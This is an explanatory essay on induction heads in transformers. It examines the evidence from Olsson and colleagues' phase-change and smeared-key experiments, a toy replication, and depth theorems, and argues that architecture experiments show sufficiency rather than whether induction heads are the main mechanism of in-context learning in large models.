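# Induction heads and the limits of architecture experiments for finding the main mechanism in large language models

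## In-context learning, induction heads and the claim about large models

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions from earlier text in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence, will usually continue in French. Because the weights don't change, any help with the fourth sentence must come from the prompt and from mechanisms the model already has.

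An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that this simple operation, or something close to it, accounts for most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had strong evidence for very small models but much weaker evidence for large ones, and they acknowledged the difference. Judging whether the proposal holds for large models requires knowing what sort of evidence can distinguish the main mechanism from one that merely works.

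### How a transformer predicts the next token

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position in a text it produces a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there one running vector per position passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to later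 layers unless one of them deletes it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the two terms in the bracket are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$.

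The first part, attention, moves information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Each head computes three short vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

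$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. One more matrix multiplication turns $r_i$ into a vector that the head adds to the stream. When the weight $a_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. Queries and keys fix where the information comes from, and values fix what the head carries over.

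The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. It can transform information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress in understanding them than in understanding attention, so they began with "attention-only" models, which leave out the MLPs. Much of the strongest evidence about induction heads comes from these models, which nobody uses in practice.

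### The induction circuit

In the text "green lamp fell and green", with one token per word, an induction head should promote "lamp" at the final "green". Two heads in different layers work together to produce this behavior.

A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the stream. The position of "lamp" now carries information about both its own token and the one before it, "green". In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "green", and its keys from the previous-token head's records.

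| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Key matches the query "green"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | "green came before" | yes |
| 3 | fell | "lamp came before" | no |
| 4 | and | "fell came before" | no |
| 5 | green | "and came before" | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there. The value vector at that position carries the token's identity, "lamp", and the head's output raises the probability of "lamp" as the next token. When one head uses information that a head in an earlier layer wrote, this is called composition.

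Elhage and colleagues found that the circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually go together are useless, so it doesn't depend on information about lamps or English. Olsson and colleagues used such sequences to define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Some researchers use "induction" more broadly, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can match contexts softly as well as exactly.

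Two layers are needed because the attention score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the stream at $i$ and the stream at $j$. Before any attention has happened, the stream at position 2 holds "lamp" and nothing about "green", so no first-layer head can single out position 2 because "green" came before it. A one-layer model therefore can't detect that "lamp" followed "green" in this particular text. It can use a cruder method, which is to learn from its training data that "lamp" is a plausible word after "green" and then raise the probability of "lamp" whenever "lamp" has appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models did a lot of this kind of copying.

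The restriction holds for models of ordinary size. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-layer transformer can perform the induction task only if its size grows at least about as fast as the length of the input. The circuit also doesn't strictly need a second attention layer. It needs a key that carries information about the preceding token. A second layer is the standard way to provide this, but a designer can also build the information into the key directly, as Olsson and colleagues did in their architecture experiment.

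### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two quite different ways.

The first measure compares a model's predictions early and late in a text. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, in units called nats. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 nats, and 15% gives 1.90. If a model's average loss is 2.30 at the 50th token and 1.90 at the 500th, the token-loss difference is 2.30 − 1.90 = 0.40 nats. A larger difference means that the model benefits more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their score for this example would be −0.40. They admit that the choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary. The language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end of their 512-token test passages. Other choices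 gave much the same results.

The second measure, few-shot accuracy, is the share of prompts a model completes correctly when each prompt includes a few worked examples of a task. For example, the correct continuation of "Peru: Lima; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya:" is "Nairobi". The 2020 GPT-3 paper popularized this sense of "in-context learning", and it is probably the one most people have in mind.

Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model can greatly lower its loss on late tokens by repeating names and phrases, but literal copying cannot produce "Nairobi", which does not appear in the prompt above. The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about mechanism. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape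 In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both and finds that the relative importance of induction heads and another type, function vector heads, depends on the measure. A claim that some mechanism does "most in-context learning" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Twelve were small models with one to six layers. Half of these were attention-only and half had MLPs. Six were "full-scale" models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest were either the small designs trained on a dataset of books or part of the architecture experiment.

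In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose early in training. It stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens, climbed to about 0.4 nats by roughly 5 billion, and then remained there for the rest of training. (The paper's training details put the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, so the window is approximate.) Induction heads, as measured by prefix matching, appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump there. The paper calls this episode a phase change. One-layer models did not go through this change. They formed no induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

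The change in behaviour also looks like induction. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models that had passed through the phase change did better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which had already occurred. They did worse on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that repeats whatever came next last time would cause this mistake, while a general gain in language skill is unlikely to.

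The timing evidence is good for the small models, which have 200 snapshots each. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, spaced so that the number of training steps doubles from one to the next. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and for most of these models the next falls at about 4.3 billion. With only that second snapshot inside the window, two developments more than a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

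Finer timing would not solve another problem, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves. During the window, a model may acquire composition in general, with induction heads as one of several products. The rise in in-context learning and the arrival of induction heads would then share a cause, and induction heads might not be responsible for most of the rise.

The level after the phase change is also odd, because it is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small models within the first ten tokens of a text. The token-loss difference starts counting at the 50th token, so it subtracts out this early advantage. If large models have a distinctive way of using very early context, this measure is poorly suited to detecting it.

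Later work shows that the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens belongs to one training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that reported onsets run from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per weight update) and the context size $C$ (the length of each sequence in tokens), and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

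$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts onset at about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 400 million for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed onsets correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. This is consistent with small and large models going through the same event, but it doesn't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from the heads that form in it.

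### The hypothesis and its evidence

Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. Besides literal copying, they include circuits that work the same way on looser matches, where the earlier word resembles the current one and the predicted word resembles what followed it. Without that extension, the hypothesis would be unlikely to cover tasks such as translation.

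They offer six arguments. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training. A change of architecture that makes the heads easier to form also shifts the rise in in-context learning. Removing the heads from small models reduces in-context learning. Some heads in a large model that pass the random-token test also help with translation and with sorting words by category. The mechanism in small models is well enough understood to show that it must help. And the measurements look continuous from small models to large ones. The paper grades the evidence in a grid, in which each cell reports the strongest of the six arguments:

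| | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contributes majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Causal" here mostly means that the authors removed heads and measured the loss of ability, which they did not do in the full-scale models. The disputed rating, in the bottom right cell, is weaker than "medium" may sound. The paper grades each argument separately, and for the majority claim in large models only the first, co-occurrence during training, gets "medium". The architecture experiment gets "weak", the examples of versatile heads count as "plausibility", and the extrapolation from small models counts as "analogy". The cell's rating therefore depends on the timing evidence, and these large models have only one snapshot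 inside the window.

Some later citations omit these hedges. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites the paper as arguing that induction heads "are the primary mechanism underlying ICL in Transformers", and Aoyama and colleagues cite it for the view that the heads are "primarily responsible". Both fairly describe what the 2022 authors argued, but neither mentions that they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

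### Four claims about a mechanism

Much of the confusion over induction heads comes from running together four claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that a mechanism can produce an ability, which a construction on paper is enough to prove. Yang and colleagues write out transformer weights that perform induction on the string ACABDACDCA and predict C as the next letter, since C followed the previous A. This shows that a transformer can contain such a circuit, but not whether any trained model does.

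The next claim is that the mechanism is sufficient for the ability. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient when the behaviour occurs with only that component active. A related claim about whole model designs is that a model acquires the ability if it can form the mechanism and has few alternatives. Both claims allow for a second mechanism that would also have been sufficient.

A mechanism is needed for an ability if removing the mechanism makes the ability disappear. This also does not show that the mechanism produces most of the ability. A component can be needed simply because all the others depend on its output. For example, removing the step that converts tokens into vectors would eliminate all in-context learning, but nobody would call that step the mechanism of in-context learning.

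The hypothesis about large models is a fourth claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, so it concerns the size of their contribution. Imagine a model with a token-loss difference of 0.40 nats. If removing all its induction heads reduces the difference to 0.30, the heads clearly contribute, but they appear to account for only a quarter of it. If removing them reduces it to 0.05, they appear to account for most of it. This arithmetic assumes that the contributions add up, which may not be true in a model with MLPs.

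*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests eight small open models on copying, comparing the effect of removing each model's strongest induction head with that of removing randomly chosen heads. Removing the MLP in the same layer had an effect comparable to removing the induction head, or larger. In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, the score changed by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. These numbers are not shares of a total, since removing one component can disturb what the other does. The paper concludes that induction circuits are causally involved in in-context learning, but it does not claim that attention matters more than the MLP.

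## The smeared-key experiment

Induction heads appear during the same part of training as the rise in in-context learning, but that alone doesn't show that one causes the other. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer's design so that induction heads could form more easily, trained new models, and checked whether in-context learning changed too.

The smeared-key experiment started from the observation that one-layer models never go through the phase change. This fits the hypothesis, since one ordinary attention layer cannot form an induction head. But "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the observation "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways. A second layer also adds parameters, heads and another round of computation, and in-context learning might depend on any of these. A better test would keep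 the single layer and add only what it needs to form an induction head.

What it lacks is a key that carries the preceding token, and the experiment supplies one directly.

### Mixing neighbouring keys

In the modified design, each attention head replaces its ordinary key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own mixing number $s$ between 0 and 1, which the model learns during training along with its other weights. Training adjusts an unrestricted number $\alpha$, and the sigmoid function $s = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ maps it into this range. The first token in a text has no predecessor, so its key stays unchanged. Olsson and colleagues call the mixed key a "smeared key".

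A head scores each position by multiplying its query with the key there, and this operation is linear, so the score is a mixture too:

$$q_i \cdot k'_j = s\,(q_i \cdot k_j) + (1-s)\,(q_i \cdot k_{j-1})$$

The second term gives position $j$ a high score when the token at $j-1$ matches the query, which no head in the first layer of an ordinary transformer can do. When $s = 1$, this term vanishes and the head is an ordinary one. When $s = 0$, each position's score depends only on the token immediately before it.

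The modification does not change the values, so a head that attends to position $j$ because of the token at $j-1$ still copies the token at $j$. A single layer can therefore do what an induction head does, which is match one token and copy the next.

### A worked example

In the five-token sequence "x the cat sat the", the model has to predict what follows the final "the". An induction head should attend to "cat", which followed the first "the". Suppose the head has learned to match copies of the current token, so that its query scores 4 against the ordinary key of any "the" and 0 against every other key. These scores are invented and already include the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$.

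With ordinary keys, both copies of "the" score 4 and the other three tokens score 0. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, the total is $54.6 + 54.6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 112.2$, and "cat" receives $1/112.2$, or about 0.9% of the attention. Nearly all the rest goes to the two copies of "the", which don't help predict "cat".

Now let $s = 0.1$. The score of "cat" becomes $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, because the token before it is "the". The score of each "the" drops to $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.4$, because neither follows another "the".

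| Position | Token | Ordinary score | Share of attention | Smeared score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | 0.9% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 2 | the | 4 | 48.7% | 0.4 | 3.6% |
| 3 | cat | 0 | 0.9% | 3.6 | 88.0% |
| 4 | sat | 0 | 0.9% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 5 | the | 4 | 48.7% | 0.4 | 3.6% |

The new total is $1 + 1.49 + 36.60 + 1 + 1.49 = 41.58$, and "cat" gets $36.60/41.58$, about 88%. If training also doubled the strength of a match from 4 to 8, the share of "cat" would reach 99.5%.

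The "x" at the start avoids an edge effect. If the text began with "the", that token would keep its ordinary key and its full score of 4, and "cat" would get only 39%. The effect hardly matters in a text of several thousand tokens.

The value of $s$ matters much more. If a match scores $m$, then "cat" scores $(1-s)m$ and each "the" scores $sm$, a gap of $(1-2s)m$. The head favours "cat" only if $s$ is below one half. At one half the three tokens tie, so "cat" gets at most a third of the attention, however strong the match. The new design therefore makes an induction head possible in one layer, but training still has to push $s$ low enough and find queries and keys that match identical tokens, and values that copy the attended token.

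### How close this comes to the real circuit

The two-layer circuit has no such conflict between the current and the preceding token. The previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head can read that part and ignore the rest. A smeared key instead adds the two tokens' keys together in the same space, where only their weights, $s$ and $1-s$, distinguish them.

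Still, a fixed rule is a good substitute for the previous-token head. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety group Redwood Research describes tests on ordinary two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced the head's learned attention with a fixed rule of attending to the token just before. The rule recovered 99% of what the model would have lost without the head. The induction head was harder to replace. A rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

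A one-layer smeared-key model can't make those two-token matches, because its query at the last position depends only on the last token and its keys reach back only one token. An ordinary two-layer model can gather earlier tokens into both its queries and its keys. The modification therefore gives a one-layer model only the simplest kind of induction head, and any benefit the model gets from context comes without the more elaborate kinds.

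Some models have another way to build induction heads, which smeared keys do not imitate. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in OpenAI's GPT-2. A head in an earlier layer finds a previous copy of the current token and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. This method requires position numbers in the residual stream. The models in the experiment keep them out of the stream, so their induction heads have to rely on keys that carry the preceding token, which smearing makes easy to build. This makes the experiment cleaner but ties the result more closely to one kind of transformer.

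### The predictions

Before giving the results, the paper sets out what two hypotheses predict.

If induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. In models with more layers, the paper predicts that the change "perhaps might happen earlier", since a previous-token head no longer has to form first. This second prediction is reasonably tentative, because smearing would save a deeper model little time if previous-token heads form quickly anyway and the slow part is learning to match and copy.

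If induction heads are only one of several major factors, part of the gain should come early in smeared-key models and the rest at the usual time. In ordinary models, the token-loss difference climbs by about 0.25 nats during the phase change, from 0.15 to 0.40. Suppose, for illustration, that induction heads supply 0.15 nats of this and that other circuits, which smearing doesn't help, supply the remaining 0.10. In a two-layer smeared-key model, the token-loss difference would then rise by 0.15 nats early and by another 0.10 at the usual time. In a one-layer smeared-key model, it would rise only early and stop at about 0.30, if the other circuits need a second layer. If induction heads were responsible for the whole gain, it would rise once in each model, by the full amount.

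So finding in-context learning in one layer fits both hypotheses. To tell them apart, one has to check how high the rise is and whether a second step follows.

### What happened

The published comparison covers a one-layer and a two-layer model with smeared keys, each with a control that uses ordinary keys. The models otherwise match the paper's small transformers, with a residual stream of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads per layer. They trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of web text and books, with roughly 10% computer code. The smeared-key models and their controls saw the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so the timing of changes during training is known far more precisely than for their large models.

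The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike its control. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. According to the paper's introduction, the formation of induction heads and the rise in in-context learning moved together. The heading of the argument contains a stronger claim, that the shift happened "in a precisely matching way".

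The paper shows these results as curves, but its text gives no numbers for the height of the one-layer model's rise or for how many tokens sooner the two-layer model improved. These numbers matter because the rival prediction depends on them. The text describes a single, earlier phase change in the two-layer model and mentions no second step at the usual time, which favours the first hypothesis. It calls the outcome "in line with the predictions" but doesn't estimate how large a second contribution could go undetected in the data.

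The one-layer result is the more secure of the two, although Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. No ordinary one-layer model in the study went through the phase change, with or without MLPs, so an unlucky control run is an unlikely explanation. The modification changes what the layer can compute, but it adds only one number per head, or 12 in a layer with millions of weights, so extra capacity is not a plausible explanation either.

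The two-layer comparison is more open to error because it rests on a difference in timing between two single runs. Barez and colleagues, summarising later work on repeated training runs, report that abilities generally emerge at similar stages whatever the random starting point, but that some runs differ substantially. A few repetitions would have shown whether this pair was typical. The training schedule also makes the number of tokens saved an imprecise measure of how much easier the circuit had become to learn. In the small models the ordinary phase change falls at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, while the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, climbs until 1.5 billion, so an earlier phase change may happen at a lower learning rate. This can't explain why the smeared-key model improved first, because the control followed the same schedule.

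### Why the experiment is stronger than a correlation

The main weakness of the timing evidence is that an ordinary model may be learning composition in general during the phase change, with induction heads as only one result. The smeared-key experiment is meant to address this weakness.

A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to compose with, but with smeared keys it still goes through the phase change, so a general ability to combine attention layers cannot be the cause. At least at this size, a key that carries the preceding token is enough to produce a sharp rise in in-context learning, without the other circuits that composition makes possible. Observing ordinary models more closely, even at many more snapshots, could not have shown this.

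Barez and colleagues, in their survey, also value the experiment, because they read it as testing whether the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop. In their words, Olsson and colleagues did this by "intervening on formation itself". Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs the head. A model might acquire an ability by one route and later come to rely on another, and removing heads at the end would reveal only the second.

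The survey compares the experiment to a forked training run, in which researchers train several copies of one saved model, change a single factor in each, and compare the results. The comparison holds if the fork comes at step zero, since the smeared-key models had their altered design from the start. The survey also treats the experiment as a forerunner of later attempts to shape models during training, such as gradient routing, a 2024 method that restricts which weights can learn from chosen data so that a given ability ends up in a known part of the network. The smeared-key result was an early sign that a design change can determine whether and when a mechanism forms.

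"Intervening on formation" slightly overstates what Olsson and colleagues did, though. They changed the key. The formation of an induction head is one consequence of that change, and the argument depends on it being the consequence that matters. They call this evidence "interventional" rather than "causal", and they grade it "medium" for small models, with or without MLPs, both for the claim that induction heads contribute something and for the claim that they contribute most.

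### Does a smeared key produce an induction head?

The argument also assumes that the one-layer model used its smeared keys for induction. Olsson and colleagues had a behavioural test for this, the prefix-matching score, which they measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. For ordinary models they had a second test, which inspects the weights for a link between a previous-token head and an induction head. That test needs an earlier layer, so it is undefined for a one-layer model, and most of the evidence in this most important case has to come from the behavioural test.

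A small, informal replication used attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters and four heads per layer, trained on an artificial task. Each sequence had 24 letters, a random block of six repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The first block is unpredictable, but a model with induction heads should predict nearly everything after it. The experimenter trained an ordinary one-layer model, a one-layer model with smeared keys and an ordinary two-layer model, then used their weights and attention patterns to work out what each had learned.

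On sequences like those in training, the one-layer smeared-key model did slightly better than the two-layer model, with an average loss of 1.24 nats against 1.40. Neither model had fully learned the task, since a perfect predictor would have an average loss of about 0.7 or 0.8 nats, all of it from the random first block.

The smeared-key model did not seem to do induction in the usual sense. Two of its heads copied the letter five places before the current one, which is always the correct next letter in a text that repeats every six letters. Finding that letter requires counting positions but not matching letters. The other two heads lowered the probability of the most recent few letters, which also helps when a letter seldom returns so soon. The experimenter called these "anti-induction" heads and suspected that they were useful only because the alphabet was so small compared with the number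 of heads.

To tell the two models apart, the experimenter then gave them a kind of sequence they had never seen, which began with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. The last 12 letters repeated either the first block or the second.

| Test sequences | Loss, one layer with smeared keys | Loss, two layers with ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|
| One block repeated, as in training | 1.24 | 1.40 |
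| Letters in pairs, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two blocks, then the first one twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two blocks, then the second one twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model had learned to copy from the first block and did terribly when the text continued with the second. The smeared-key model handled both and did somewhat better on the second. The two models had nearly the same training loss but had learned different procedures. The smeared-key model could match on the preceding letter, but it apparently solved much of the task another way.

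This doesn't overturn the original result. Copying from a fixed distance works on sequences that always repeat after six letters but is nearly useless on books and web pages, where repetitions come at every distance, so a model trained on such text gains much more from matching tokens. (A head that always attended 24 places back would also pass the behavioural test, because the test sequence repeats every 25 tokens, but it is hard to see why training on natural text would produce one.) The toy models do show that smearing allows an induction head to form but doesn't guarantee it, so a lower loss doesn't prove that one is present. Anyone who repeats the experiment on different data should check the heads as well as the score.

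### One layer, two layers and "larger"

For a claim about large language models, the size of the models tested matters more than any of this. The paper's main text reports that in-context learning forms earlier with smeared keys "for two-layer and larger models", but according to the model description further down, the paper presents smeared-key models "only at one-layer and two-layer sizes". The authors may well have trained deeper ones, since they mention many experiments they left out of the paper. But the published evidence stops at two layers, so the main text alone gives too broad an impression of it. Barez and colleagues repeat the broader claim, writing that the transition moves earlier "in deeper models".

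A two-layer model is much smaller than a large language model. One of the paper's full-scale transformers has six layers of the same width as those in the smeared-key models, with 42 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Two of those layers, including their MLPs, hold about 14 million parameters. The paper's largest model has 13 billion, roughly 900 times as many. Anthropic already had the full-scale models and used them for several projects, so a smeared-key version of any of them would have required a new training run. Researchers have since tried similar changes at larger scale. For example, *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) presents a design that also aims to make induction heads easier to learn.

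The experiment should also be less informative in larger models. Olsson and colleagues note that the modification makes a bigger difference to smaller models. A one-layer model can't build the circuit without smearing. A two-layer model can, so smearing only makes the circuit form earlier. A 40-layer model has plenty of heads that could pass on the preceding token, so making one of its many possible circuits slightly easier to build may have little measurable effect. A small effect in such a model would therefore be weak evidence against induction heads, and the large effect in a one-layer model is also weak evidence about the 40-layer model.

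"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" says the experiment suggests that induction heads are "the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context ...", but rates it "weak" as evidence about large models, even for the modest claim that induction heads contribute something there. One caveat is that it is easy to imagine that "in larger models, this mechanism isn't the whole story". Larger models have more heads, and elsewhere the paper names other circuits built by composition as the most compelling alternative, since these might form in the same window and together contribute more than induction heads do.

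The paper's other caveat is that the experiment does not rule out a mechanism that keeps "changing over the course of training". The smeared-key models trained for about 10 billion tokens, and the ordinary phase change takes up much of the first third of that. In the paper's large models, the phase change ends after perhaps 1 or 2% of training. An induction head could cause the whole early rise and still lose much of its importance by the end of training.

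## Why a sufficient mechanism need not be the main one

The smeared-key experiment gave a one-layer model keys that carry the preceding token, and in-context learning appeared. Theorists have since proved that, without such keys, a one-layer model can do induction on long inputs only if it is very large. These results support what Olsson and colleagues concluded about small models. They are much weaker evidence about large models, where several mechanisms may be available and the question is how much each contributes.

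### What the depth theorems prove

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as outputting, at each position in a sequence of $n$ tokens, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the length of the vectors, and $p$ is the number of bits in each stored number. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed and only $p$ has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the minimum product by 1,000 for one layer but only doubles the product needed for two.

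The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has a list of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know Alice's $i$-th bit. Alice doesn't know $i$ and can send Bob only one message. That message must contain at least $k$ bits. If it had fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes get the wrong answer.

Suppose that some one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob build a sequence from Alice's bits, kept in order. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's list is 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?. The earlier "?" was followed by 0, so the transformer outputs 0 at the final "?", which is the bit Bob wanted.

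Neither of them has the whole sequence, but they can still compute the output together. At the last position, a head adds up the values at all positions, weighted by attention, and divides by the total weight. Both sums split into a part from Alice's positions and a part from the rest:

$$r = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the weighted sums of values, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the total weights. Each weight depends on the final "?", which both people know, and on the key at a single position, which depends only on the token there. So Alice can work out $A$ and $Z_A$ from her own bits. She sends Bob the average $A/Z_A$, which is $m$ numbers, and $\log Z_A$, which is one more, and Bob does the rest. For $h$ heads her message has at most $C\,hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Since it lets Bob recover any bit he likes, it must have at least $k$. The sequence has $n = 2k+1$ tokens,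 so

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

Smeared keys break one step of this proof. The key at each of Alice's bits now also contains the marker before it, which only Bob knows, so Alice can't compute her weights and the bound no longer follows. This is a useful check on the experiment's design, because smearing gives one layer exactly what the proof assumes it lacks.

The theorem describes how the required model size grows with the length of the input, and the bound can be loose at realistic sizes. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, each of the 12 heads works with 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the product is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, far more than the 512 tokens in a test passage. So the theorem does not rule out induction by an ordinary one-layer model on passages of that length. Only experiments can show whether training would lead to such a solution.

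Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, did find a large accuracy gap between trained one-layer and two-layer models. They generated sequences of characters in which a few "trigger" characters kept the same successor throughout a sequence but got new successors in the next one. After a trigger's first appearance, two-layer models predicted its successor with 95% to 99% accuracy, against about 55% for one-layer models. When the same triggers recurred in every sequence, the second-layer head responded only to those characters, but when the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character. Since the head that formed depended on the data, a proof about the architecture could not have predicted which one it would be.

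A known construction can even be misleading about trained models. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi et al., 2024) studied sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous $k$. Existing two-layer designs for learning such a pattern from context used $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each distance back. But trained models with a single head per layer could handle $k = 4$ with two layers and $k = 8$ with three. There are now at least three theoretical designs for $k = 8$: two attention-only layers with eight heads in the first, four attention-only layers with one head each, or three standard layers with one head each. A model's success at the task doesn't show which of these it resembles, if any.

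### What a one-layer model leaves out

Olsson and colleagues argue partly by elimination. They see no mechanism other than induction heads that could be driving in-context learning in the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage's team had reverse-engineered. This argument is persuasive for a model small enough to search, but it becomes less so with every added layer and MLP, because a model with more parts has more ways to use its context.

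Even the one-layer smeared-key model is not restricted to induction. Its keys carry the preceding token, and a head can use that information in any way its queries and keys allow. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, write the score that an induction head gives to position $\nu$ as

$$x_L^\top W^* x_{\nu-1}$$

where $x_L$ is the vector for the current token, $x_{\nu-1}$ is the vector for the token before position $\nu$, and $W^*$ is a matrix. If $W^*$ gives high scores only to identical tokens, the head does exact matching. Other matrices produce other heads. After the word "costs", for example, a head might attend to whatever followed a dollar sign earlier in the text. This head doesn't look for an earlier "costs", so it isn't doing induction, but it needs a key that carries the preceding token just as much as an induction head does. The prefix-matching scores are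 evidence that some heads in the smeared-key models matched repeated tokens. They don't reveal how much of the improvement came from that matching.

Deeper models can build a larger family of such heads. Wang and colleagues prove that extra heads in the first layer can collect several preceding tokens, which lets the second layer match whole phrases. They also prove that MLPs allow much more general measures of similarity. In all these designs, the first layer only gathers neighbouring tokens and the second does the matching, so an architecture change that makes gathering easier helps all of them.

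In deeper models, learning to compose layers could also cause both induction heads and other circuits to form. One-layer models can't form circuits that need composition, so the one-layer result can't rule out that these other circuits contribute. Over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change. Crediting induction heads with all of it, as Olsson and colleagues note one might "naively" do, would be correct only if no other useful circuit formed at the same time.

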